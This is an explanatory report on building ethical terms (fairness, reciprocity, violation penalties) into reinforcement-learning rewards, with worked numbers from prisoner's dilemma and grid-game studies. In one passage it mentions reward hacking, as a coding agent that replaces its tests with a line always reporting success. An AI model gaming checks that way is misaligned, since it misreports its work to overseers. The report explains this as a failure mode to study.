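# Fairness and reciprocity scores in an AI system's reward, and how to penalise broken rules

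## What it means to put ethics into a reward

Machine ethics is the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically towards people and one another. A growing part of the field uses reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and shifts over time towards the actions that earned higher rewards. The direct way to get a system to share rather than steal is to raise the reward for sharing and lower it for stealing, and this is also the most common method. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) sorted research published before January 2024 by which part of the learner each team changed. They list 22 papers that changed the reward function and eight that changed the policy, the next most common choice.

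### Agent, policy and return

Researchers call the learner an agent. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as its cell in a grid or the moves so far in a game), takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

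Designers write a reward for each step, but training maximises the return, which is the total over all steps, and the difference is easy to overlook. Knox gives an example in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, where an agent on a grid should reach a goal square as fast as it can. A reward of −1 per step works, because the return is then minus the travel time. A reward of +1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for every other step fails, though it looks just as sensible. The return then counts steps towards the goal, so the best policy is to approach, back away and approach again without ever arriving.

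Many training methods also discount later rewards. They multiply a reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The discount factor determines how much future consequences weigh against an immediate gain, which matters a good deal when other parties can retaliate.

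### The composite reward

A designer who wants both a finished job and decent conduct can write the reward as a sum:

R = R_task + w_F F + w_P P − penalty × V

R_task is the reward for doing the task. F is a fairness score, such as how evenly the agent's action divides a resource. P is a reciprocity score, which is high when the agent returns the treatment it received. V is the number of violations, usually 0 or 1 per step, flagged by a violation detector (the code or model that checks whether the agent broke a rule). The weights w_F and w_P set how much the designer will trade task reward, fairness and reciprocity against each other. Some designers add a judged score for respect or dignity, with its own weight.

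Suppose a step earns 4 for the task, F is 0.5 with a weight of 2, P is −1 with a weight of 1, and the agent breaks one rule at a penalty of 3. The composite reward is 4 + 1 − 1 − 3 = 1. Training uses only this total, so a step that breaks no rules, earns 1 for the task and scores zero on F and P would have the same effect on what the agent learns.

Each of these scores is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designer uses in place of what they care about. When the two differ, training optimises the proxy. Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The online essay *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a coding agent that earns points for passing tests and replaces the tests with a line that always reports success.

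A composite reward can also fail when every term is measured correctly, because the terms can add up to the wrong ranking. In Knox's illustration, a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of road and then −1 for crashing, a return of 3. A car that stays parked earns 0, so crashing scores higher. Knox and his colleagues checked nine published reward functions for autonomous driving, many of them sums of this kind, and found that seven gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked.

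### A game for testing ethical terms

The prisoner's dilemma is the example from here on. Two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives player A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns one more point by defecting (4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects). The same holds for B, so two selfish players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. A social dilemma is a situation like this, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. The exact numbers are chosen for convenience, but their order is standard, as in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025). A player who betrays a cooperator gets the most, mutual cooperation gives each player an intermediate amount, mutual defection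 gives each a small amount, and a player who is betrayed gets nothing.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) explains that defection remains the rational choice when a game is repeated a known number of times, but that semi-cooperative strategies can be worthwhile when the players do not know when the game will end. Whether A does better by cooperating then depends on the discount factor, γ. Suppose B starts by cooperating and afterwards copies A's previous move. Steady cooperation gives A a return of 3/(1 − γ), and steady defection gives 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation is better whenever γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.9 the returns are 30 for cooperation and 13 for defection, so even an agent with no ethical term in its reward has reason to cooperate with this opponent. At γ = 0.2 the returns are 3.75 and 4.25, so defection is better.

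In a single round, the task reward alone leads to defection. If every defection counts as one violation with a penalty of 2, defecting earns 2 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector. Cooperating still earns 3 and 0, so it becomes the best policy. However, this makes the agent exploitable, since it will keep cooperating with an opponent who always defects, earning 0 every time. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes the same trade-off in earlier work on language models, where ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may leave the models more open to exploitation by self-interested agents. This risk is one reason to include a reciprocity term alongside the penalty.

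### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Designers have long added terms to rewards, usually to speed up learning rather than for ethical reasons. An agent rewarded only at the goal learns slowly, so they add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, although *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that some authors use the phrase for any change to a reward.

Hints can go wrong when an agent learns to collect the extra reward repeatedly instead of pursuing the goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They first rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward whenever it was heading towards the goal.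 The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to do so repeatedly rather than try to win.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical version of the bicycle example. Four positions lie in a row before a goal. Each move along the row earns −1, and the final move into the goal earns 100, so a direct ride from the far end earns −3 + 100 = 97. With a bonus of 3 for each forward move along the row, the direct ride earns 106. But a forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so each back-and-forth adds 1 to the return. Without discounting, the agent can increase its return indefinitely by moving back and forth.

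The repair is to charge for moving back exactly what the agent received for moving forward. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward of every transition the term

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

The potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9. There is no discounting (γ = 1). A move forward again earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a move back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. A back-and-forth therefore totals −2, the same as in the original task. The direct ride still earns 106.

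The cancellation still holds with discounting. With γ = 0.9, a move from potential 0 to potential 3 adds 2.7, and the move back adds −3, which counts as −2.7 because it comes a step later. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards form a telescoping sum. Each potential in between is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only γᵀ Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). Single moves in a loop may still carry a positive shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, but no policy can raise its return by looping. If an episode could end in two places with different potentials, the shaping would favour one ending over the other, so the usual convention sets the potential of every final state to zero. Klassen's row has only one ending, so the potential of 9 at its goal does no harm.

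*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves in general that a shaping term of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. The term lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of those actions stays the same. The paper's second result, as *Robusta* (2021) restates it, is that for any shaping term without this form, there is some environment and some task reward for which no policy that is best under the shaped reward is best for the original task. Bahrpeyma rightly takes this to mean only that no other bonus is safe in every environment, since one can still be harmless in a particular environment.

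A recent experiment shows how much the form of the bonus matters. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid through a single gap in a wall or in a strip of lava. In 20 runs, agents received a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for retreating, and none learned the task. An episode that ran out of time earned a total bonus of about 11, while the reward for the task itself was at most 1. When the bonus used the same measure of distance in potential form, agents learned the task reliably with the wall and less reliably with the lava.

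The potential form also had a drawback. In early training on the lava task, with the wider of two fields of view, agents with a straight-line distance potential died in 53% of episodes, against 23% with no shaping. Stepping into the lava took an agent from a negative potential to a final state with potential zero, which gave it an immediate shaping reward. That reward cancelled out over the whole episode, and the best policy still avoided the lava. The theorem covers only the policy that training should end with, so it doesn't limit the harm an agent does during training.

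### Why ethical terms get no protection

In ordinary reward shaping, the designer trains the system on the sum of the task reward and a shaping term, but judges the result by the task reward alone. An ethical term can't be judged this way, because the designer adds it when the best policy for the task reward is unacceptable. The term fails if it leaves that policy unchanged.

In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agent makes one decision, and either choice ends the game. A potential-based term would therefore subtract Φ(start) from the payoff of both actions, and defection would keep its one-point lead whatever Φ was. Only a term that is not potential-based can lead the agent to cooperate, and for such terms the theorem does not guarantee that the new best policy is the one the designer intended.

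A fairness reward can create the same kind of loop as the bicycle example. Suppose an agent earns a fairness point whenever it gives a coin to a poorer player and loses nothing when it takes the coin back. It can keep earning points by passing one coin back and forth. Deducting a point for each coin taken back stops this, but with a full potential-based correction the fairness term also stops influencing the best policy. One option is to score the final division of coins once, at the end of the episode. This changes the best policy without rewarding the agent for circulating coins, but it gives the agent less guidance along the way.

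Knox recommends first writing a reward that ranks outcomes correctly, then adding any hints to speed up learning, and keeping the two separate. His group examined eight driving papers with shaped rewards in detail, and none explicitly described this separation. Under this division, the terms for fairness, reciprocity and violations belong in the reward that ranks outcomes, because they describe what the designer wants. The designer can then add hints in potential-based form.

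### Scores and derivatives

Ethical terms often contain pieces that calculus cannot handle, such as a count of broken rules or a grade from a judge. This is less of an obstacle than it may seem. A score is any procedure that returns a number. It is differentiable if one can also compute how the number would respond to a tiny change in the input. Policy-gradient methods, a family that includes the algorithm in the lava experiment, need only the number. In their simplest form they adjust the policy's parameters θ after each episode in proportion to

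return × ∇ log π(action | state)

where π(action | state) is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken, and ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to θ. The derivative applies to the policy. The return is just a multiplier.

In a simple example, a policy has one parameter, θ, and a higher θ makes cooperation more likely. The policy currently cooperates half the time against an opponent who always cooperates. For the standard logistic policy, the derivative of the chosen action's log-probability is +0.5 after cooperating and −0.5 after defecting, and the update multiplies this by the reward. Cooperation earns 3 and raises θ by 1.5 units, while defection earns 4 and lowers it by 2. On average θ falls by 0.25, so the agent becomes more likely to defect. With a penalty of 2, defection earns only 2 and lowers θ by 1, so θ rises by 0.25 on average. The penalty can come from a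 plain "if" statement because it doesn't need to be differentiated.

Differentiability matters in two other situations. The first is when the score comes from a trained model, such as a neural network that learned to grade respect from human ratings. Engineers normally train such a network by gradient descent, so its output must be differentiable with respect to its parameters, but the policy update above still uses only that output. The second is direct optimisation, where the designer passes gradients through the score into the system instead of using trial and error. A raw count of violations gives no useful gradient because it is flat almost everywhere and then jumps. Designers replace it with a smooth approximation, which adds another proxy between the training signal and the rule.

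### An early attempt: ethics shaping

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to avoid writing ethical scores by hand. They assumed that most human behaviour is ethical whatever its goal, so that records of people going about unrelated business could supply the norms. Their method estimates how likely people are to take each action in each state, and compares this with the agent's own probabilities. The size of the adjustment depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a number that is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ:

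- The agent loses c_n × D if it favours an action more than people do and people almost never take it.
- The agent gains c_p × D if it favours an action less than people do and people very often take it.
- Otherwise the reward stays as it was.

The constants c_n and c_p correspond to the penalty and the weight in the composite formula. The second rule also partly limits looping, because the bonus stops once the agent chooses the action as often as people do.

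In one test, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk. The task reward is 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step, and it does not depend on how the robot treats the 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. All 48,620 shortest routes earn the same task reward. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones. It comforted more of them than the simulated humans did, without a significant delay in learning the route.

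However, Wu and Lin simulated the human data with a random walk that obeyed the two rules about babies with probability 0.95. The test therefore shows that the method can recover norms deliberately built into clean data, but real records would be messier. The method also assumes that rare conduct is wrong, so a reward based on it would penalise unusual kindness as well as unusual cruelty.

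## Turning fairness into a number

A designer has to choose a formula for F, the fairness score in the composite reward. An outcome that is fair under one common formula can be unfair under another. Some formulas give the whole group a single score, while others score each agent by how its payoff compares with everyone else's.

### Measures for a whole group

Suppose three agents can end up with payoffs of (4, 4, 4) or (5, 8, 12). The second outcome is less equal, but every agent has more in it. Designers commonly use four measures to compare outcomes like these:

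- Total welfare is the sum of the payoffs. It ignores who receives them, so (5, 8, 12) and (0, 0, 25) both score 25.
- The position of the worst-off is the smallest payoff. The rule of making it as large as possible is known as maximin, and the philosopher John Rawls is its best-known advocate. It ignores everyone above the bottom, so it ranks (6, 6, 6) over (5, 8, 12) even though two of the three agents have less.
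- The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when all payoffs are equal and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything.
- The product of the payoffs, often called Nash welfare, rewards both size and balance. For a fixed total it is largest when the payoffs are equal, and it falls to zero if any agent gets nothing.

The Gini coefficient is the sum of the gaps between every pair of agents, with each gap counted twice, divided by 2 × N × total, where N is the number of agents and total is the sum of their values. The gaps in (5, 8, 12) are 3, 4 and 7, so the coefficient is 28 / (2 × 3 × 25), or about 0.19.

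| Measure | (4, 4, 4) | (5, 8, 12) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 12 | 25 | second |
| Worst-off | 4 | 5 | second |
| Product | 64 | 480 | second |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.19 | first |

Only the Gini coefficient favours the first outcome, because it doesn't measure how much anyone has. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves it unchanged. If F is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a group in which everyone is equally poor gets the maximum score of 1.

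The product makes no sense when payoffs can be negative, because two losses multiply to a gain. Researchers therefore usually add a constant to every payoff first. They also tend to use the sum of the logarithms, which ranks outcomes the same way. The logarithm is one of the concave transforms that designers use when they combine scores.

### Scores for a single agent

In most experiments on social dilemmas, every agent learns from its own reward, so each needs its own fairness term. The most widely used one comes from economics. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike inequality in both directions, and wrote the utility of person i as

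U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is person i's payoff, and both sums run over the other people j. The first sum adds up how far i is behind those who have more, and the second adds up how far i is ahead of those who have less. α sets the penalty for being behind, and β the penalty for being ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, liken the two terms to envy and guilt.

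Social value orientation, an idea from social psychology, concerns the balance between an agent's own payoff and the payoffs of others. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, use a version that expresses this balance as an angle:

θ = arctan(average payoff of the others / own payoff)

The designer picks a target angle and subtracts w × |target − θ| from the agent's reward, where w is a weight. At 45°, an agent has exactly as much as the others have on average. In the outcome (5, 8, 12), the poorest agent has 5 while the others average 10, so its angle is about 63°. The richest agent's angle is about 28°. With a target of 45°, both lose reward, although only the richest has more than its share.

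### Levelling down

With α = 0.5 and β = 0 in the inequity aversion formula, the poorest agent in the outcome (5, 8, 12) is behind the others by 3 and 7, so its shaped reward is 5 − 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. In the outcome (4, 4, 4) there is no inequality, so its shaped reward is 4. If this agent can bring about either outcome, training will lead it to choose (4, 4, 4), in which every agent has less, itself included.

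This is levelling down, which means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. It doesn't require an extreme weight, because the poorest agent's shaped reward in the second outcome is 5 − 5α, which is below 4 when α is above 0.2. The angle penalty gives the same result when w is above about 0.054 per degree.

The two terms in the inequity aversion formula differ in how easily they reward waste. In a group of three, an agent's score rises by α/2 for every unit that a richer agent loses, so any positive α rewards it for destroying that agent's payoff when doing so doesn't reduce its own. An agent ahead of both others can also reduce inequality by throwing away its own payoff. Each unit it throws away lowers its score by 1 and raises it by β through reduced inequality, so it gains only if β is above 1. Total welfare, the minimum and the product never reward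 either kind of waste.

Hughes and colleagues observed levelling down in a small game called Take apples. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and the left room starts with twice as many apples as the right. The agent on the right has a button that removes every apple the other has not yet collected. Pressing it gains that agent no apples, and only agents averse to being behind pressed it, while those with no fairness term did not.

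In a companion game, the richer agent could press a button to hand over its uncollected apples. Agents averse to being ahead did so significantly more often than selfish ones, even though this could only reduce their own payoff. The β term made agents generous in this game because giving was the only way to reduce the gap.

### What inequity aversion did in 2018

The main experiments by Hughes and colleagues, then at DeepMind, are now mostly of historical interest, but later work still uses their games and their version of the formula. Groups of five agents played two games on a grid, earning a reward of 1 per apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch never recovers once agents have taken every apple in it. In both games, agents could fine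 one another with a beam that took 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's.

The original formula compares final payoffs, whereas in these games apples arrive at different moments. An agent that has just eaten would look rich for one step and poor the next. The researchers therefore compared running totals that fade over time:

e(now) = γλ × e(one step ago) + r(now)

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a second factor between 0 and 1. If γλ is 0.9, an apple eaten ten steps ago still counts as 0.35.

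Ordinary learning agents did badly in both games. Each half of the formula fixed the problem in one game, with the strongest results at α = 5 and β = 0.05. In Cleanup, when groups of five agents were averse to being ahead, two of the five came to do large amounts of cleaning. An agent that is ahead can quickly shrink the gap by clearing waste, which creates apples for others. Aversion to being behind did not help, since fining another agent does little to make cleaning more attractive.

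In Harvest the pattern reversed. Aversion to being ahead brought a small improvement, while aversion to being behind brought a much larger one, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the ones that took too much, and they learned to hold back. The patches survived, but the group lost huge amounts of reward to the fines. The α term gives no reason to avoid that loss, because a fine closes a gap just as well as a gift does.

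When the researchers also delayed the fairness penalty, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that it worked partly as an early warning. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, so agents struggle to connect the damage to the overharvesting. A penalty for being ahead, or a fine from an envious neighbour, arrives at once.

Agents penalised for being ahead of others were easy to exploit, and groups did well in Cleanup only when most of their members had this penalty. Hughes and colleagues noted that designers would have to choose the mix of agents carefully in games where the players' positions differ.

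### When opportunities are unequal

In the 2018 games, every agent had the same abilities and rewards, so unequal earnings were fairly good evidence that agents had behaved differently. Demir and colleagues drop that assumption, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which player B has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Each cell gives A's payoff first, in years lost.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
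|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **A defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each player still gains one year by defecting, whatever the other does. But when B betrays A, B gets −5 and A gets −3, so comparing raw payoffs makes A, the victim, look favoured. This outcome is also the most equal of the four, with a gap of two years between the players, compared with five under mutual cooperation.

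Adding inequity aversion with α = β = 0.5 makes matters worse. If A cooperates, B's shaped reward is −6 for defecting and −8.5 for cooperating, so B now gains 2.5 by defecting, up from 1. For A, who is always ahead, the fairness term favours cooperation. If B cooperates, A gets −3.5 for cooperating and −4 for defecting. The same rankings hold if the other player defects, so training would lead A to cooperate and B to defect.

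Demir and colleagues propose three corrections. The first is to compare agents on their own scales. Each agent's running total becomes

(current value − lowest value so far) / (highest value so far − lowest value so far)

which lies between 0 and 1. Applied to the payoffs in the table, this gives both players 0.67 for mutual cooperation and 0.33 for mutual defection, while a betrayer gets 1 and the victim 0. Now the equal outcomes are the ones in which both players behave alike. For social value orientation, the correction also removes an ambiguity. With raw payoffs, an agent that gains while others lose and one that loses while others gain can have the same negative angle, though the first is selfish and the second generous.

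The second correction multiplies each agent's fairness weights by a factor specific to that agent, so that agents with more influence over the environment face a stronger fairness term. Demir and colleagues compare this to progressive taxation. The third correction deals with what each agent knows about the others. An agent reads the scaled running totals of the agents it can see, and for the rest it uses the most recent reading held by any agent in view. Information therefore passes from neighbour to neighbour and sometimes arrives late.

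### Testing the corrections

They tested the corrections in two games, each with an unequal-rewards version and an unequal-abilities version. In Coins, two agents collect red and blue coins for a reward of 1 each, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour takes 2 from that agent's reward. Agents cooperate by collecting only their own colour. The unequal-rewards version gave one agent 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5, and scaled the losses too. The unequal-abilities version gave one agent an advantage by making only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps after it took a coin of the wrong colour.

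The other game was Harvest with ten agents, where the beam removed its target from play for 25 steps instead of fining it. In one version, half of the agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other half earned 1.5. In the second version, half of the agents had a beam with a wider reach.

The uncorrected terms failed when apple rewards were unequal. Under inequity aversion, low-reward agents were so far behind that they received heavy penalties and stopped moving, leaving the apples to the high-reward agents. Under social value orientation, both types fired the beam equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents were aiming at them, since removing a richer agent narrows the gap. With the corrections, both types harvested and the difference in time out of play disappeared.

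In Coins with unequal rewards, agents with no fairness term took every coin they could and averaged a return of about zero. Plain inequity aversion produced some cooperation, though less from the high-reward agent. With the corrections, both agents learned to collect only their own coins, and learned faster. Agents with the corrections also cooperated more, or sooner, in the two versions with unequal abilities. These results come from ten training runs per method, which the paper reports as learning curves.

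These results are good evidence against raw equality, but weaker evidence for each correction alone, because Demir and colleagues tested the three together. They also set the agents' factors by hand, mostly well above 1. In Coins, for example, inequity aversion used a factor of 4 for the low-reward agent and 12 for the high-reward one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing the strength of the fairness term separately for each type of agent.

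### Errors from an agent's own range

Dividing by an agent's own range creates a new problem, because the range covers only what the agent has experienced, which may be much less than it could have had. Suppose A takes most of the apples in a shared orchard. A's running total has varied from 0 to 10 and is now 6, so A scores 0.6. B's total has never been above 2 because A leaves so little. It is now 2, so B scores 1. The corrected formula treats B as better off and, through the β term, penalises B for being ahead. It cannot distinguish a difference in natural opportunity from one that an agent has imposed on another.

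In one experiment, the range appears to have reflected conduct as well as circumstances. In the version of Coins with the odd advantage, the advantaged agent had the wider range, and Demir and colleagues attribute this to that agent's defection, which provoked the other agent to defect.

Extreme events can distort the scale too, because the highest and lowest values never move back. If a fine of 50 once pushed an agent down to −50 and its best value is 10, then having nothing scores 0.83 for the rest of training, which wrongly suggests that the agent is doing well. Early in training, the range is instead so narrow that small fluctuations fill it. Demir and colleagues found that the ranges settled quickly in their games, so early noise is less of a concern. Stable ranges do not solve B's problem in the orchard, though, since one agent can keep another's range stable by keeping it poor.

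Whether to normalise depends on what the designer thinks agents are owed. In the prison example, a designer who normalises takes the extra five years as given and measures only how each player behaves under that condition. A designer who thinks the extra years are themselves unjust would want the raw gap to count.

### Fairness without access to other agents' rewards

An agent can calculate inequity aversion only if it knows how well the other agents are doing. In a simulation the programmer can give each agent the others' rewards, but a car from one manufacturer has no access to the objectives of a car from another. The local readings in *Fairness over Equality* still depend on agents sharing how well they are doing.

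Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, propose that each agent estimate the rewards of others from its own experience. The agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies this model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. These estimates replace the true rewards in an ordinary fairness formula. The agents still need to see each other's observations and actions during training.

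The inequity aversion score adds a forecast to the running total of past earnings. Without the forecast, an agent that has been cleaning the river looks poor even when apples are about to grow for it. The forecast adds the future earnings that the observing agent would expect if it were in the other agent's position.

The table shows results from Clean Up (the paper's version of the 2018 game) with five agents, averaged over eight training runs. Nash welfare is essentially the geometric mean of the agents' returns, so it has the same scale as an average return. The "benevolence" term adds the other agents' average outcome to an agent's reward.

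| Fairness term | Total return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and forecast | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

Benevolence can't reward levelling down, because an agent's score always rises when others have more. It also gave the highest total in the table. But the group split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. With inequity aversion using estimates, the total was about 12% lower than with benevolence, but the agents shared both the apples and the work almost evenly.

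The version with true rewards had no forecast, so this result doesn't show that estimates are better than true rewards. Adding the forecast doubled the harvest of the agents using estimates. Mohamed and colleagues also report that agents with true rewards and a strong penalty on being ahead stopped eating apples entirely. Any agent that ate looked far ahead of whichever agents were cleaning, and the whole group ended up equal, with no apples. The researchers had to use a weak penalty in the version in the table.

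Agents using inequity aversion with estimated rewards and the forecast earned nothing in Clean Up when they could see only the 15 × 15 squares around them, unless they had a memory of earlier steps. The reward estimates were still accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The forecast was at fault, because removing it brought the return back to 111, and adding it to agents with true rewards also reduced their return to nothing.

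Mohamed and colleagues also gave the agents different tastes: two of the five valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. An agent that judges others by its own reward cannot detect this difference. The high-value agents ate about as many apples as the rest and ended up with about twice the return. But the same happened when agents used true rewards, so the test doesn't show whether judging others by one's own tastes does harm.

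Their results also show that a good fairness score can easily mislead. In a version of Harvest with seven agents, benevolence with true rewards raised the total return from 211 to 657, but about 560 of that went to one agent, and Nash welfare, which rewards both a large total and an even split, fell from 30 to 6. The highest Nash welfare in that game, 42, came from a control whose reward contained no information about the other agents, so one can infer little from Nash welfare about why an outcome came about.

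Fairness also depends on the period over which one measures it. In Escape Room, three of five agents must lose 1 each to hold a lever while the other two leave through a door and receive 10 each. The best possible total is 17, and several methods reached it, but the same three agents held the lever every time. No division within one episode could be much fairer. The researchers then gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes, and discounted the gains of agents that had been ahead. In the version with inequity aversion, the total fell to about 13, and the worst-off agent's average return rose from −1 to about 1.3. Most of the drop in the total occurred because too many or too few agents often pulled the lever at once.

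### Rewarding a rise in the minimum

A designer can avoid levelling down by scoring the position of the worst-off directly. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) built agents that check the lowest well-being in the group before and after each action. The fairness term is +0.4 if this minimum rose, −0.4 if it fell and 0 if it stayed the same. Moving the group's well-being from (4, 4, 4) to (5, 8, 12) scores +0.4, and moving it back scores −0.4. Taking from better-off agents adds nothing to the score unless the minimum rises.

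The paper also describes the penalty in a second way, as applying when an agent could have raised the minimum but chose not to. This rule is much more demanding because it punishes failing to help as well as doing harm. The formula and the algorithm both use the first version.

Four agents lived on a grid, where they gathered berries, ate them to stay alive and could throw them to one another. In one scenario, each agent could harvest only from its own allotment, and some allotments grew more berries than others. In the other, tall agents could reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. The comparison group had no fairness term in its reward. Both groups earned 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent, so the comparison agents also had a reason to share. To avoid giving the Rawlsian agents more reward overall, the researchers lowered what those agents earned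 for finding and eating berries from 1 to 0.8.

Over 2,000 test episodes in the allotment scenario, the average minimum well-being rose from 7.2 without the Rawlsian term to 10.8 with it. The Gini coefficient of well-being fell from 0.20 to 0.10, and total well-being rose from 51.5 to 59.8. With the term, the agents also threw berries in a wider range of circumstances. The differences in the other scenario were in the same direction but smaller.

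The worst-off agent improved most clearly in well-being, the quantity that the reward measured. Woodgate and colleagues defined well-being as the time an agent had left to live, given its health and the berries it carried. The evidence that the worst-off agent ate more is weaker. It ate 4.5 berries on average against 3.8 in the baseline, but this difference was not statistically significant. The groups also survived for almost the same time, 48.2 steps against 47.4 out of a possible 50.

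The rule also discards a lot of information. It gives no credit for helping the second-poorest agent, or for helping one of two agents tied at the bottom. And because it counts the direction of a change but not its size, an agent can gain reward by going in a loop, like the bicycle that circled its starting point. Suppose an agent lets the minimum drop from 6 to 4 in one step and then restores it in four steps of 0.5. Without discounting, it loses 0.4 once and gains 0.4 four times, a net gain of 1.2, though the minimum is back where it began. Making the reward proportional to the size of the change would remove this gain, since the fall and the rise would cancel.

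## Turning reciprocity into a number

A fairness score depends on what each agent ends up with. A reciprocity score, the P in the composite reward, depends on how an agent treats a partner given what that partner did earlier. The same defection can be exploitation after one history and retaliation after another, so a designer must first decide which part of the history counts. Researchers use the word "reciprocity" for at least three kinds of conduct, and each requires different information:

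- Direct reciprocity is returning what a partner did. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) ties it to pairs that meet repeatedly. The scorer needs a record of how each partner has treated this agent.
- Indirect reciprocity is helping those who have helped others. The scorer needs an up-to-date reputation for everyone, so somebody has to observe and judge dealings in which the agent took no part.
- Non-exploitation is refraining from defecting against someone who cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, the scorer needs only the partner's last move.

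Even direct reciprocity is hard to record when many agents interact. If ten agents share an orchard and the apples run out, it may be unclear who defected. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) therefore restricts its method to two-player games, where a defection can come from only one opponent.

### A penalty for exploiting a cooperator

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, expressed non-exploitation as a reward of −5 whenever their agent defected against an opponent that had cooperated on the previous move, and 0 otherwise. They called this agent deontological, after the branch of ethics that judges actions by rules. It was a Q-learner, which updates an estimate of the return from each move in each situation. It played 10,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against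 each of several other learners, in 100 runs per pairing.

By the end of training, the deontological agent never defected. It reached mutual cooperation with most of the other moral agents, but a selfish agent exploited it in every run.

The reward does not favour cooperating with a defector over defecting, so the agent presumably kept cooperating because of how the program chose between equal values. After the other player defects, both moves earn 0, and after either move the agent can still earn 0 in every later round by cooperating. The agent's value estimates all started at 0, so the two moves stayed exactly tied. Tennant and colleagues left open what an agent would learn under a norm of punishing defectors.

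### Training a language model with the rule

Two years later the same team applied the idea to a language model. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, compared four rewards:

- The game reward is the model's own payoff.
- The deontological reward is −3 for defecting against an opponent that cooperated on the previous move, and otherwise 0.
- The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs.
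- The combined reward is the model's own payoff, minus 3 if it breaks the deontological rule.

Under all four, the model lost 6 for any answer other than the two permitted moves. The payoffs came from this report's standard prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what the model receives for cooperating and for defecting if the opponent repeats its last move.

| Reward | Opponent cooperates again: cooperate / defect | Opponent defects again: cooperate / defect |
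|---|---|---|
| Game | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Deontological | 0 / −3 | 0 / 0 |
| Utilitarian | 6 / 4 | 4 / 2 |
| Combined | 3 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

The deontological rule forbids exploitation but does not require the model to defect in response to defection, so it scores only half of reciprocity. The utilitarian reward favours cooperation by 2 points whatever the opponent did. Only the combined reward favours answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The incentive to retaliate comes from the game payoff, because defecting always earns one more point.

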